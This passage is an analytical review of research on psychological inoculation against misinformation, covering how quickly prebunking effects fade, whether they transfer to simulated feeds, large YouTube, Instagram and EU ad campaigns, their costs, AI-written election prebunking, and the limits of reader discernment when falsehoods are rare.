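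Despite that uncertainty, and although a false claim needn't use any of the strategies, teaching them looks like a better use of a reader's time than teaching distrust of AI. A reader can notice an appeal to fear without knowing who or what wrote the text. Noticing it also gives the reader a reason to doubt that claim more than others, which a general warning doesn't. The tax experiments are consistent with this. The warning about fake experts and invented statistics, which the article used, seemed to do more than the warning about AI's biases, although the difference could be chance and the articles differed too. None of these experiments compared a warning about the source with a lesson on strategies, using the same readers and the same claims.

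## How long the gains last and whether people use them unprompted

Most experiments measure only what people can do when asked, minutes after a lesson. A few researchers have tested people days or weeks later, and others have let people scroll through a feed without asking them to look for anything.

### How fast the effect fades

The most thorough study of how the gains fade is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues. In five experiments with 11,759 Americans, they measured the effects of a text, a game and a video at intervals of up to about a month. Some participants got a booster, a repeat or reminder of the lesson, after eight or nine days.

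The text reported that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and it refuted a misleading petition like the one in van der Linden and colleagues' 2017 experiment. Participants later read the petition and estimated how many climate scientists agree. Those who played the game, Bad News, rated the reliability of misleading posts. Those who watched the video, a 30-second version of the one on emotional language, rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative and neutral posts. The table gives the difference between trained and untrained people as Cohen's *d*.

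| Lesson | Straight after | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video (everyone also took a test straight after it) | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Among the lessons that weren't immediately followed by a test, the text had the most lasting effect. People who read it twice did better than those who read it once, but the difference could be due to chance. The effect may have lasted partly because people only had to remember one number, which is easier than remembering six manipulation techniques. The text said that 97% of climate scientists agree, and the test asked what percentage agree.

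The game lost more than two thirds of its effect in nine days. It may still have been helping a little, because with about 120 people in each group, the experiment would have missed a real effect of 0.24 roughly half the time. A five-minute booster game improved players' memory of the lesson. But a month after the original game, neither the players who got the booster nor those who didn't rated misleading posts reliably differently from the control group. The paper's conclusion that boosters consistently restored the effects is overstated for the game.

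Most of the fading happens early. The text's effect fell from 0.74 to 0.38 in the first eight days, but was still 0.28 after 29 days. Had it kept shrinking at the initial rate, about 0.07 would have remained (0.74 × (0.38/0.74)^(29/8)). Maertens and colleagues compare the pattern to ordinary forgetting, which is also fastest at first. They found no sign that protection grew for a few days while people worked out their own counterarguments, as some inoculation researchers had expected and McGuire had suspected in 1961.

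In the text and game experiments, just under half of the participants due to return after a month dropped out, and in the last video experiment 60% did. Dropout was similar across the groups, so the comparisons are probably fair, but they describe people willing to complete several surveys about misinformation, and less interested people may well forget faster. The people who finished the last video experiment had an average age of 53, compared with 46 in the two earlier video experiments, which used the same survey panel and the same kind of age quotas.

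In another experiment, cited in *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, the effect fell from 0.95 to 0.28 within a week. Students on the Bihar course kept most of their gain for four months, but they had spent six hours in class.

In the *Peer Review File* that accompanies the booster paper, one reviewer objected to calling a 30-day effect "long-term" and to comparing such lessons with vaccines, since childhood vaccines work for years. The researchers replied that memory researchers call anything beyond a few seconds long-term. That is correct, but a school or a government planning for an election would take the term to mean much longer. The researchers also added a statement that psychological inoculation generally protects less than a medical vaccine and wears off faster.

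### The test that works as a lesson

The video's effect seems to have lasted well, with 78% of it left after a month. But everyone in that experiment rated ten posts right after watching, and this practice matters a lot.

Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, showed people an inoculation video and tested only some of them straight away. Two days later, the people who had taken the early test were still better than a control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones (*d* = 0.42), but those who had only watched the video were not (*d* = 0.01). A second experiment, using a game instead of a video, gave very similar results. The early test seems to have helped people remember the lesson by making them use it.

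The claim that a video can work for a month applies to people who also practised on ten posts in a quiz. Maertens and colleagues count the quiz as a booster, and they acknowledge that without a booster the effects of the game and the video lost statistical significance within two weeks. People who see a prebunking advertisement before a YouTube clip don't get that practice.

It also casts doubt on older follow-up studies that tested the same people repeatedly. In an earlier experiment with a misinformation game, described in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefit lasted three months among players who were tested repeatedly, but had worn off after two months among those who weren't. The researchers meant the tests to measure the protection, but the tests also helped maintain it.

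### Why memory seems to matter most

Inoculation theory has traditionally held that a lesson protects people by making them feel threatened, which motivates them to defend themselves. A rival explanation is that the lesson works for as long as people remember it. Maertens and colleagues measured memory with a quiz on the lesson's content, and motivation with statements such as that thinking about misinformation motivates people to resist it.

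In all three formats, people who remembered more of the lesson resisted misinformation better. Motivation mattered less, and in the game experiment it made no significant difference except by improving memory. But people who remember a lesson well may also be more attentive in general, which would help them judge posts anyway. The booster results are stronger evidence because the researchers assigned boosters at random.

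In the last video experiment, one booster repeated the original video. A second explained emotional manipulation again but without the emotional music and the warning. A third had the music and the warning but taught nothing. The table shows how each booster affected people about three weeks later. The memory column compares each group with people who saw the original video once, and the last column compares each group with people who never saw it.

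| Second video | Gain in memory | Effect on judging posts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.26 |
| Original video again | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Explanation only | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The explanation did best and the warning alone did almost nothing, which fits the memory account. The result for rewatching the original video fits it less well. Rewatching improved memory at least as much as the explanation did, but it hardly improved people's judgement of posts. The difference between 0.25 and 0.44 could be chance, since the margins of error overlap. If it isn't, remembering the facts of a lesson doesn't fully explain why the lesson works.

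The experiment is also a poor test of motivation, because the warning video didn't make people more motivated. One reviewer, the inoculation researcher John Banas, doubted it would ever have worked, since a person who feels threatened still needs some content to think about. The finding is better read as practical advice that a reminder should repeat what to look for and why it misleads, not just tell people to be on their guard. In another of the experiments, the 30-second video worked as well as one lasting almost two minutes, so Maertens and colleagues suggest spending money on repeating short lessons instead of making longer ones.

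### Answering a question and noticing for oneself

Suppose someone who watched the video on emotional language sees a post about a "horrifying" new parking charge. If a researcher shows them the post and asks how manipulative it is, they know which post to examine and what to look for. On their phone, the same post appears among holiday photographs and football scores, and they have a second or two to become suspicious, remember the video and apply it. Psychologists call the difficulty of using in one setting what was learned in another the transfer problem.

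Wang and colleagues tested this in a simulated social media feed called Yourfeed. Participants scrolled through part of the feed, watched an unskippable video of about 90 seconds, and then continued scrolling. The video was either the one on emotional language from the 2022 trials or one about bananas, curling or freezer burn. In the instructions, the researchers asked people to browse as they usually would and didn't mention manipulation. They recorded likes, shares and how long each post stayed on the screen.

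An opening study without any video confirmed that people behaved in the simulated feed much as they do on real platforms. They spent longer on negative posts and shared them more, and they liked positive posts more. The next four studies, with 3,832 participants in total, tested the video with different posts:

| Study | Posts after the video | What the feed contained | Effect of the video on sharing |
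|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | Real tweets | None |
| 3 | 60 | Real tweets | None |
| 4 | 60 | Researchers' posts showing five techniques, with neutral ones | None |
| 5 | 27 | Researchers' posts showing emotional manipulation, with neutral ones | Less sharing of manipulative posts (*d* = 0.16) |

The video reduced sharing only when the feed contained just neutral posts and posts that researchers had written to show the technique it taught. The effect in that feed was close to the 0.21 that Roozenbeek and colleagues found in the 2022 trials, where people saw such posts one at a time and said whether they would share them, so putting the posts in a scrolling feed did little to weaken the effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers mixed in posts that used scapegoating, personal attacks and other techniques. The data on sharing in that study were about 50 times as likely if the video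 made no difference as if it had an effect.

The two studies with real tweets are weaker evidence against the video. The researchers used software to score how positive or negative each tweet was, but an emotional tweet isn't necessarily manipulative. Someone who had learned the lesson properly would have no reason to avoid a cheerful post about a holiday. Study 4 matters most to the argument because its posts were clear examples of emotional manipulation.

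The contrast between studies 4 and 5 isn't entirely clear either. People in study 4 liked manipulative posts slightly less after the video (*d* = 0.12), but this fell just short of significance and weakened when the researchers left out inattentive participants. In study 5, likes didn't change. The most likely explanation is that viewers in study 4 learned to recognise the technique but didn't use what they had learned, since the same video had taught people to recognise it in earlier trials. Wang and colleagues can't confirm this because they never asked participants to identify the technique.

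The test conditions favoured the video in other respects. The sound was on by default in three of the four studies, participants could not scroll past the video, and they saw the relevant posts within minutes. Wang and colleagues argue that a lesson that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real platform, where people are more distracted.

### Inoculation against climate doom

A newer experiment had a more hopeful result. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) studied extreme portrayals of climate change that may leave people feeling hopeless. They assigned 521 British adults to watch a short video about either emotional manipulation in headlines or drawing. The manipulation group also saw climate examples, such as changing "climate crisis" to "climate apocalypse". Everyone then answered a comprehension question and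 scrolled through a simulated feed of 12 headlines, with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four on other subjects.

After seeing the feed, participants rated how manipulative the climate headlines were on a scale from 1 to 7. Trained people rated the doom headlines 5.34 on average, and untrained people rated them 4.40. Both groups rated the ordinary headlines about 3.3. The lesson therefore made people better at separating the two kinds of headline (*d* = 0.68) without making them more suspicious of climate news in general.

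People's behaviour in the feed, where nobody had asked them to look for manipulation, changed less. The table shows the average number of doom headlines, out of four, that each person responded to in these ways:

| Response | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Disliked | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Flagged | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Shared | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The largest change was an increase in dislikes. Sharing fell by one share for every seven people, but the evidence for this is borderline (p = .04, and the margin of error on the effect size includes zero). Likes and comments didn't change. Overall, trained people engaged with the doom headlines slightly more than the control group, which could lead platforms that promote posts with more reactions to show those headlines more widely.

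These results may conflict less with Wang and colleagues' than they seem to. The training included examples about climate change, as did two thirds of the feed, so people hardly had to apply the lesson to a new subject. The feed was also short, and a third of it was the kind of headline they had just learned about. O'Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that real feeds are unlikely to look like this and suggest testing other mixtures. The comprehension question may also have acted as a small quiz, which Wang and colleagues' participants didn't get. Yourfeed didn't record dislikes or flags, so Wang and colleagues would have missed any disapproval that the emotional language video led people to express.

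The evidence so far suggests that people can use a lesson unprompted when the feed closely matches what they have just learned, but even then the effect on sharing is small. To be protected, people need to notice a trick unprompted, in a mixed feed, weeks after the lesson. Neither experiment tested people after a delay, and together with the results on forgetting, this means nobody has shown that people can do this.

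### What inoculation researchers say in reply

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, which describes an Instagram campaign, comes closest to a direct reply. It argues that simulated feeds don't represent how people respond to advertisements on a real platform. This is a fair criticism of any simulation, including the one in the climate doom experiment. But the Instagram campaign also measured recognition by asking users about a headline, so although it found better recognition even five months later, it can't show that users noticed manipulation without being asked.

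An experiment with a checklist offers some counter-evidence. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023), 2,430 British participants went through a feed of 30 posts about health, politics and finance, half of them real misinformation and half legitimate. One group first saw a list of things to check, such as the source, the purpose and the number of spelling mistakes, and chose the three that mattered most to them. That group liked or loved misinformation about half as often as the control group.

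This was an easier test than scrolling, though, because each post appeared on its own screen and everyone had seen a notice at the start that some posts might be misinformation. The checklist group also reacted less to legitimate posts. Their odds of sharing fell by about half for both misinformation and legitimate posts, so the checklist seems to have made people more reluctant to share in general, not more selective.

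Other results suggest that recognising manipulation does not necessarily change how people behave. Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, tried to discourage people from spreading hostile posts about political opponents. In three experiments with 3,276 people, a video or text reduced how much participants said they would engage with such posts. In three more, with 1,878 people, it did not change what participants wrote about the topic themselves.

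The developers of the emotional language video also tested whether it changes behaviour on Twitter. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) listed 967,640 accounts that followed people with at least one tweet flagged as misinformation, then paid for advertisements showing either the video or an unrelated one. They found no meaningful change in how much anger, fear or sadness people posted or retweeted. In both groups of the first of their two studies, about 0.47% of tweets with links led to unreliable sites.

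This null result is weak evidence that the video doesn't work. Twitter's system aimed the advertisements at only about 30% of the accounts on the list, and only about a quarter of those accounts appear to have seen the video, so at most 7.5% of the sample did. If the video had reduced sharing among its viewers by as much as it did in Wang and colleagues' fifth study, the average effect across the whole group would have been about 0.01 standard deviations. Such data can also easily mislead, because the researchers found significant effects that contradicted one another depending on whether they compared an hour, a day or several days around the campaign.

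More generally, Roozenbeek and colleagues partly agree with the critics. A lesson can stop someone sharing a false post only if they remember it, are about to share the post, and would be sharing it by mistake rather than out of habit or political loyalty. Few people meet all these conditions, so the researchers think that a light lesson such as a video may be unable to change sharing on a large scale. They still hope it has benefits that sharing doesn't measure, such as helping people ignore bad content. That is possible, but Wang and colleagues found no consistent change in how long people spent on manipulative posts.

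### When machines add volume and variety

None of these experiments set out to test machine-written posts. Wang and colleagues' real tweets date from September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and researchers wrote the rest of their posts. Any claim about how language models affect forgetting and transfer is therefore an inference.

Machine writing can't reduce the effect on sharing much further, because that effect was already undetectable with human tweets. Adding four other techniques to the feed was enough to remove the video's effect, and a language model can produce posts in any number of tones and styles, which could make lessons harder to apply. But real feeds already had this variety when people wrote nearly everything in them. The only change may be that a campaign is less likely to fill a feed with the single, recognisable kind of post on which the lesson does work.

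Seeing more manipulative posts could give readers more practice, since each one they recognise might work as the quizzes did. However, the quizzes in these experiments told people to examine every post, and someone who scrolls past a manipulative post without noticing it gets no practice. Scrolling past seems likelier, because noticing is the step that failed in the mixed feed.

Lesson designers may have to choose between lessons that last and lessons that carry over to new falsehoods. In Maertens and colleagues' experiments, the lesson that lasted best without a test was a text about one specific claim. Its effect faded more slowly than that of the game, which taught six techniques. The researchers think specific lessons are easier to remember and apply, but such lessons don't carry over to the new falsehoods that a language model can keep producing. Broader lessons might, but people seem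 to forget them sooner. The experiments can't establish this, though, because the text and the game differed in so many other ways.

Booster quizzes could make up for some of the forgetting, and a model could cheaply write new posts for them. People would still have to take the quizzes, and remembering the lesson better wouldn't necessarily make them think of it while scrolling. A short reminder in the feed wouldn't rely on memory, but Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that the effect of a single accuracy prompt lasts between a few seconds and an hour.

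## Reaching millions of people

Even a lesson that helps only a few viewers in a hundred could matter if enough people watched it. Since 2022, Google and a few partners have run prebunking videos as adverts on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. These campaigns are the largest tests of the videos outside the laboratory, although the platforms usually let researchers ask each viewer only one question.

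### Adverts on YouTube

Roozenbeek and colleagues finished their 2022 video experiments with a field test on YouTube. For 15 days, they ran two of their 90-second videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as skippable adverts before other videos. The adverts targeted American adults who had recently watched political or news videos. They reached about 5.4 million people, and 967,347 watched for at least 30 seconds.

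Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of those viewers a headline, such as one claiming that the country must either improve its schools or deal with street crime, and asked which technique the headline used. There were four possible answers, including "none of these". About 4% of those asked responded, giving 11,432 answers, and 11,200 similar users who hadn't seen a video also answered.

Viewers answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often. The standardised effect was 0.09, just short of the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect they would care about. The false dichotomies video had a larger effect (0.13) than the emotional language video (0.05). In the laboratory, their effects on recognising the technique were 0.68 and 0.49 respectively, so the effects here were 80 to 90% smaller.

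Still, half of the viewers answered more than 18 hours after the advert, and they had come to the platform to watch something else. It is mildly encouraging that some of them had learned something.

### Google's campaign before the European elections

The largest campaign ran from 15 May to 19 June 2024, around the European Parliament elections. Google and Jigsaw worked on it with Moonshot, a company that tackles online harms. Moonshot's *Building Resilience to Misinformation in Europe* describes three 50-second cartoons in which a detective spots scapegoating, personal attacks meant to discredit someone, and information presented out of context (decontextualisation). Time magazine called them election ads, though none mentioned the election.

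The videos came in 27 languages, with paid advertising in Belgium, France, Germany, Italy and Poland. Moonshot aimed them at people aged 45 and over, who vote more than younger people and whom schools can't reach.

Moonshot reports that the adverts reached over 120 million people. YouTube invited 304,565 viewers to answer one question within 48 hours, and viewers recognised the technique 1.53 percentage points more often than people who hadn't seen the video. Two of the three videos had no effect in Poland, and one had none in Germany. Moonshot multiplied the gains by the number of people reached and concluded that at least 1.5 million viewers, about one in 80 of those reached, had become better at recognising manipulation.

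Both totals are probably too high. Moonshot's reach figures for the three videos add up to about 120 million in the five countries, so the headline number seems to be their sum, which may count people who saw two videos twice. When Moonshot later made a similar estimate from survey data, it also treated any gain below 0.8 points as zero. Because chance pushes some results up and others down, keeping the high ones while rounding the low and negative ones to zero makes the total too large.

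### The same videos in 12 countries

Moonshot then tested the videos in an experiment, which Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) report in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*. Three months after the elections, 19,735 people aged 45 and over watched either one of the cartoons or a film of the footballer Lionel Messi's career highlights. They then judged manipulative and neutral posts. One manipulative post blamed teenagers' online shopping for the failure of local businesses, while its neutral counterpart gave the percentage of Americans with a shopping addiction.

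The 50-second videos made people rate manipulative posts as slightly more manipulative and left ratings of neutral posts unchanged. The videos widened the gap between the two ratings by 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, depending on the video. By this measure, they slightly improved people's judgement without making them more suspicious in general.

Participants also had to name the technique, if any, in each post. The figures in the table come from Biddlestone and colleagues' supplement.

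| Video | Manipulative posts answered correctly, without and with the video | All posts answered correctly, without and with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Scapegoating | 45% → 58% | 47% → 49% |
| Decontextualisation | 31% → 42% | 37% → 39% |
| Discrediting | 52% → 60% | 49% → 50% |

The total hardly rose because people got worse at recognising that a neutral post used no technique. For the scapegoating posts, correct answers of this kind fell from 48% to 41%. All six videos, including three 20-second versions, had this effect. Moonshot's claim that the campaign did not make people distrust accurate information is therefore only partly right. Biddlestone and colleagues suggest that the wrong answer options, some of which named techniques the videos hadn't mentioned, may have confused people.

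The paper's main result for naming techniques looks much better, with gains of 0.20 to 0.38 standard deviations in "technique discernment", but this score mostly measures how ready people are to name a technique, which is closer to response bias than to skill. Biddlestone and colleagues describe calculating it by subtracting the share of neutral posts people got right from the share of manipulative posts they got right, so getting worse at neutral posts raises a person's score.

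The effects on sharing were also small. Every video made people more willing to share neutral posts, which accounts for most of the improvement in what the researchers call sharing decisions. Only the 50-second decontextualisation video made people less willing to share manipulative posts, and the change was very small (0.04). The scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share manipulative posts (0.07).

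Results varied a lot between countries, and the scapegoating and discrediting videos helped better-educated viewers more. By Moonshot's figures, the scapegoating video improved judgement by 3.7 percentage points among people with a high level of education and 0.6 among those with a low level. Biddlestone and colleagues worry that campaigns could widen the gap between people who already judge well and people who don't. But they tested many combinations of videos and viewer groups, so some of the differences will be due to chance.

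The experiment also gives a rough idea of how well people remembered the campaign. Of the 12,635 participants whose answers the researchers list, 406 (3%) said they had seen their video before. Even if all of them lived in the five countries with paid advertising, they would probably make up only about one in 20 participants there, although Moonshot says the campaign reached the entire YouTube audience of that age. Those who remembered a video were more confident that they could spot manipulation but mostly worse at it. They were also more willing to share every kind of post, so they may simply tend to answer yes.

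### Nineteen seconds on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* reports a field study in which a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34 in February 2025. The advert used an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying" cancer as its example.

Of those users, 45,285 (12%) watched at least half of the advert. Between one and ten days later, Instagram showed them a poll with a made-up headline and two possible answers, fearmongering and false dilemma. Of the 403 viewers who answered, 59.6% were right, compared with 38.2% of the 403 people who answered in a comparison group that hadn't seen the advert. The 21-point gap was more than four times the one on YouTube, and five months later it was 22 points.

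I doubt that the advert itself had this large an effect. Instagram's advertising tools don't allow random assignment, so the researchers put people born in April, July or October in the comparison group, which is a sensible substitute. But the trained group included only people who had chosen to watch at least half of a video about manipulation, while the comparison group included anyone in the right age range. People who choose to watch that much may well be better at the quiz to begin with. The YouTube test has the same weakness.

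This could also explain why the gap didn't shrink. The benefit of a lesson usually fades within weeks, but a difference between two kinds of people would remain after five months. The follow-up also used a new set of answers, 244 from viewers and 432 from the comparison group, so it can't show that any particular person remembered the lesson.

The comparison group also did worse than chance. They were right 38% of the time, when guessing would have made them right half the time, so something about the headline or the two labels must have led them towards the wrong answer. A viewer who remembered only that the advert was about frightening headlines could do better just by picking "fearmongering". The poll had no neutral headline, so it can't separate better judgement from a readiness to see fearmongering everywhere.

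### What a campaign buys

The three campaigns published enough data to estimate how many extra people could name a technique afterwards. The YouTube and Instagram estimates in the table count people who skipped the video as having gained nothing. The European figure uses Moonshot's own total.

| Campaign | People reached | Watched enough to count | Gain on the quiz question | Extra people able to name the technique, per 1,000 reached | Advertising cost for each of them |
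|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, United States | 5.4 million | 967,347 | 5 points | 9 | About $1 |
| Google, five EU countries | 120 million | Not published | 1.5 points | 13 | Not published |
| Instagram, United Kingdom | 375,597 | 45,285 | 21 points | 26 | About $0.75 |

Each YouTube view of 30 seconds or more cost about 5 cents, so 20 views cost a dollar and helped one person. The Instagram adverts cost $8.25 for every thousand times they appeared, or about $7,300 in all. Neither figure includes the cost of making the videos, and the Instagram figure depends on taking the 21-point gap at face value.

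Showing these videos is cheap, but spending more helps only up to a point. If every adult in a country of 50 million adults watched a video like the ones on YouTube, the campaign would cost about $2.5 million, and about 2.5 million more people would be able to name one technique the next day. A bigger budget can't raise that number unless the video improves or people watch it again, and teaching another technique would take another campaign.

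The quizzes also make the videos look more effective because every headline in the YouTube and Instagram quizzes used the technique in question, so viewers could not lose marks for wrongly suspecting a neutral one. In the European experiment, the scapegoating video raised correct answers by 13 points on manipulative posts but by only two or three on all posts. If the adverts worked in the same way, a quiz that included neutral headlines would have shown a much smaller gain.

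Being able to name a manipulation technique doesn't necessarily lead people to share fewer false posts. The emotional language video that ran on YouTube is the one that didn't change what people shared in a mixed feed. The cost of preventing each false share is therefore unknown, and some of these videos may not prevent any.

### Prebunking that a model writes

A language model can write lessons as easily as it writes propaganda. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested such lessons on American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Unlike the videos, these lessons addressed particular rumours. One set was about voter rolls, such as dead "ghost voters" and voters supposedly 150 years old. The other was that enough non-citizens were voting in Arizona and Nevada to change the result.

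OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the articles about the new rumours, following instructions the researchers had developed in earlier work. In that work, they gave a model examples of misinformation with the relevant facts, had experts review its drafts, and revised the instructions until the drafts were good. They found no evidence that the model's articles worked less well than human ones.

The other format was a chatbot with the same content, which used three copies of the model in turn. The first classified the voter's message as an answer, a question, a complaint or an attempt to hijack the conversation. The second tracked the script and decided whether to move on. The third wrote the reply, using the article and facts from the American government's cybersecurity agency. This kept the conversations similar enough to compare.

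The first wave had 5,432 registered voters, of whom 4,808 talked to the chatbot and 624 read articles. In each format, about half got the prebunking and the rest got AI-written material on making a voting plan and on the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two published articles that spread the rumours. About a week after the election, 4,385 of them answered the questions again. The table shows the difference prebunking made on scales from 0 to 10, with the two formats combined.

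| Outcome | Straight after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours the material covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Confidence in the count of one's own ballot | +0.07 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Confidence in the county's count | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |

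Average belief in the rumours was 4.7 beforehand. A fall of 0.32 is equivalent to about one voter in 30 going from complete belief to complete disbelief while nobody else changed. The fall was nearly the same among Democrats, Independents and Republicans, which is unusual for such a partisan subject. Reading the rumours raised belief by about 0.19 among people who hadn't had the prebunking, while belief fell by about 0.13 among those who had.

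The effect on the other topic is more surprising, since nobody had refuted those rumours for these voters. Linegar and colleagues take it as a sign of broader resistance. A simpler possibility is that the chatbot's facts about election security counted against both sets of rumours.

Confidence in the national count rose by less, and most of the gain had disappeared after the vote. The election result made Republicans, whose candidate had won, much more confident in the count, a shift several times as large as the effect of the prebunking.

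Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article, but they found the two about equally good at reducing belief in rumours, with the chatbot somewhat ahead on confidence in elections. The comparison is imprecise because so few participants read articles. If those readers varied as much as the sample as a whole, the margin of error on the articles' effect was about 0.3 points either way, as large as the effect itself. The data can rule out a big advantage for the chatbot but not a moderate one.

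The chatbot also failed to hold some people's attention. Of those who got it, 31% sent fewer than three messages, even though a survey company had recruited them for the study. Among people who properly engaged with their material, belief in the rumours fell by 0.46 instead of 0.32. The 0.46 figure is less trustworthy because slightly fewer people engaged with the prebunking chatbot than with the neutral one, so the two groups may have differed.

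The study also measured only belief in false claims. Voter rolls do contain errors, and it would be useful to know whether reading these articles made voters less willing to believe accurate reports of them.

### What cheaper writing does and doesn't change

Refutations of particular claims used to be slow to write, but a language model now does most of that work. If they are quick to write, and their effects may also last longer, the case for teaching general techniques instead is weaker than it was in 2022.

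Speed also helps. A Spanish fact-checker told Moonshot that one of the best examples of a disinformation campaign appeared the day before an election, when little reliable information was available to counter it. A model could draft a reply within minutes.

But a refutation written by a model has to be right, whereas a false story only has to be plausible. An election office that published an invented statistic would give its opponents a better story than the one it was refuting, so somebody still has to check each article. Somebody also has to guess which rumours are coming. This was easy for Linegar and colleagues because they chose the rumours themselves, and because claims about dead voters and non-citizens recur in American elections.

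Writing was never the main expense. The town's water company, which expects a rumour that its new meters cause headaches, could use a model to produce a clear explanation in six languages in a morning. It would still have to get residents to read it, and most people don't open a letter about water meters until they have a reason to worry about them. On Instagram, nine plays in ten stopped before the halfway point of a 19-second video. The $7,300 went on ad space, and a free script wouldn't have kept people watching.

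Language models don't make it easier to earn people's trust either. When Moonshot asked Europeans who should deliver such a campaign, they favoured industry experts, scientific and academic organisations, independent creators, and friends and family. Politicians, celebrities and religious organisations came last. A model can write like a doctor, but a doctor still has to agree to put their name to the text. In other campaigns, Moonshot found that videos with local influencers could work better than cartoons but cost more and took longer to make.

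Platforms also control delivery. The Instagram researchers needed Meta's approval to run adverts on social issues, and Meta's software showed the advert to the people most likely to respond, who may not be those who most need it. Someone spreading a false story faces some of the same obstacles, but readers tend to share angry and hostile posts without being paid to, and are unlikely to do the same for a cartoon about scapegoating.

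### Who pays

Google paid for most of this evidence. Jigsaw funded the Instagram campaign, and Google and Jigsaw funded the study by Biddlestone and colleagues, some of whom work for Jigsaw or Moonshot. Jigsaw staff also helped design the YouTube videos. Google sells advertising space, so it has a commercial interest in showing that these adverts work. That doesn't make the results wrong, and several of them are unflattering.

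It isn't clear whether any platform is still paying for prebunking campaigns. The Instagram and European studies were published in 2026 but describe work from 2024 and 2025, and the Instagram campaign of February 2025 is the most recent platform-funded one covered here. Linegar and colleagues had a grant from a charitable foundation. At the prices the Instagram researchers paid, a charity or an election authority could afford a national campaign without Google's help, as long as the platforms were still willing to sell it ad space.

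## Human discernment as a safeguard

How much a society can rely on readers' judgement depends partly on how good that judgement is and partly on how often readers see falsehoods. The experiments usually show people equal numbers of true and false items, which hides the effect of how common falsehoods are.

### When most of what people read is true

A reader who rejects 70% of false items and 30% of true ones has a d′ of about 1.05, which is respectable by the standards of these experiments. The table shows the results when this reader judges 1,000 items.

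| Share of items that are false | False items rejected | True items rejected | Chance that a rejected item is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a typical experiment | 350 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 70% |
| 10% | 70 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 21% |
| 1% | 7 of 10 | 297 of 990 | 2% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for news as a whole. Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*, estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media diet and all news at most 14.2%, so fake news was about 1% of the news. The estimate predates ChatGPT and counts only known fake news sites, so it leaves out misleading stories in ordinary outlets and rumours passed between friends. Someone in a message group devoted to vaccine rumours would be much nearer the first row.

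When falsehoods are rare, better judgement catches few more of them and mainly stops readers from rejecting true stories. The briefing on persuasion strategies by Guo and colleagues raised d′ by about 0.2, which would take this reader from catching 70% of falsehoods and wrongly rejecting 30% of true items to roughly 73% and 27%. In 1,000 items with ten falsehoods, the reader would catch 0.3 more falsehoods and wrongly reject 30 fewer true items. For half of the rejected items to be false, while still catching 70% of the falsehoods, the reader would need a d′ of about 3, far above what any lesson described so far has achieved.

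A doubtful reader can check an item instead of rejecting it. At two minutes a check, about what the quicker fact-checkers needed for minimumwage.com, our reader would spend ten hours on the 304 suspicious items and find seven falsehoods. But someone who checks only the three stories a week that they mean to act on or pass to friends would spend six minutes a week.

### What more machine-written text would change

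Graphite, a search marketing company, estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language articles on the web were mainly machine-written. It relied on an automatic detector and counted what people publish, not what they read. Graphite also found that machine-written articles were much less common among Google's high-ranking results.

The distinction matters because unread pages don't affect the calculation above. If someone kept reading the same number of true items, they would have to read eleven times as many false ones for falsehoods to rise from 1% to 10% of their reading.

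Even if people could learn to recognise machine-written text, the skill would become less useful for judging truth as ordinary newspapers, councils and companies used the same tools to write honest text. Suppose that 1% of the items people read are false, and that machines write 90% of the false items and 5% of the true ones. If a reader recognised machine text perfectly and rejected all of it, about 15% of the rejected items would be false, compared with 1% of items picked at random. Once machines wrote half of the true items, less than 2% of the rejected items would be false.

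### How much to ask of readers

There is a good practical case for inoculation. Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter (2022) class it as a "boost", an intervention that improves people's ability to choose and that they are free to ignore. Laws against false information carry more risk, and *Countering Misinformation* notes that authoritarian governments have used them against critics. Readers can also apply the training to private messages, which platform labels and fact-checkers may not reach. Inoculation is cheap too, so even a small effect could be worth the money.

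The same paper lists three weak points: people have to volunteer, the lesson has to resemble the falsehood, and there was little evidence about behaviour on real platforms. The list was fair in 2022, but later experiments on sharing in mixed feeds and on Twitter have mostly strengthened doubts about real-world effects. The case for a cheap extra layer of protection still holds, but it gives a government no reason to spend less on other safeguards.

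Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier think the threat is exaggerated. In *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023), they argued against three common fears about generative AI. They expected more misinformation to have little effect, because there was already plenty and demand limits how much of it people consume. They expected the same of better-written misinformation, because producers could already write well enough, and of personalised messages, because there is little evidence that they are more persuasive. Simon and Altay broadly kept to this view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a 2025 paper on elections.

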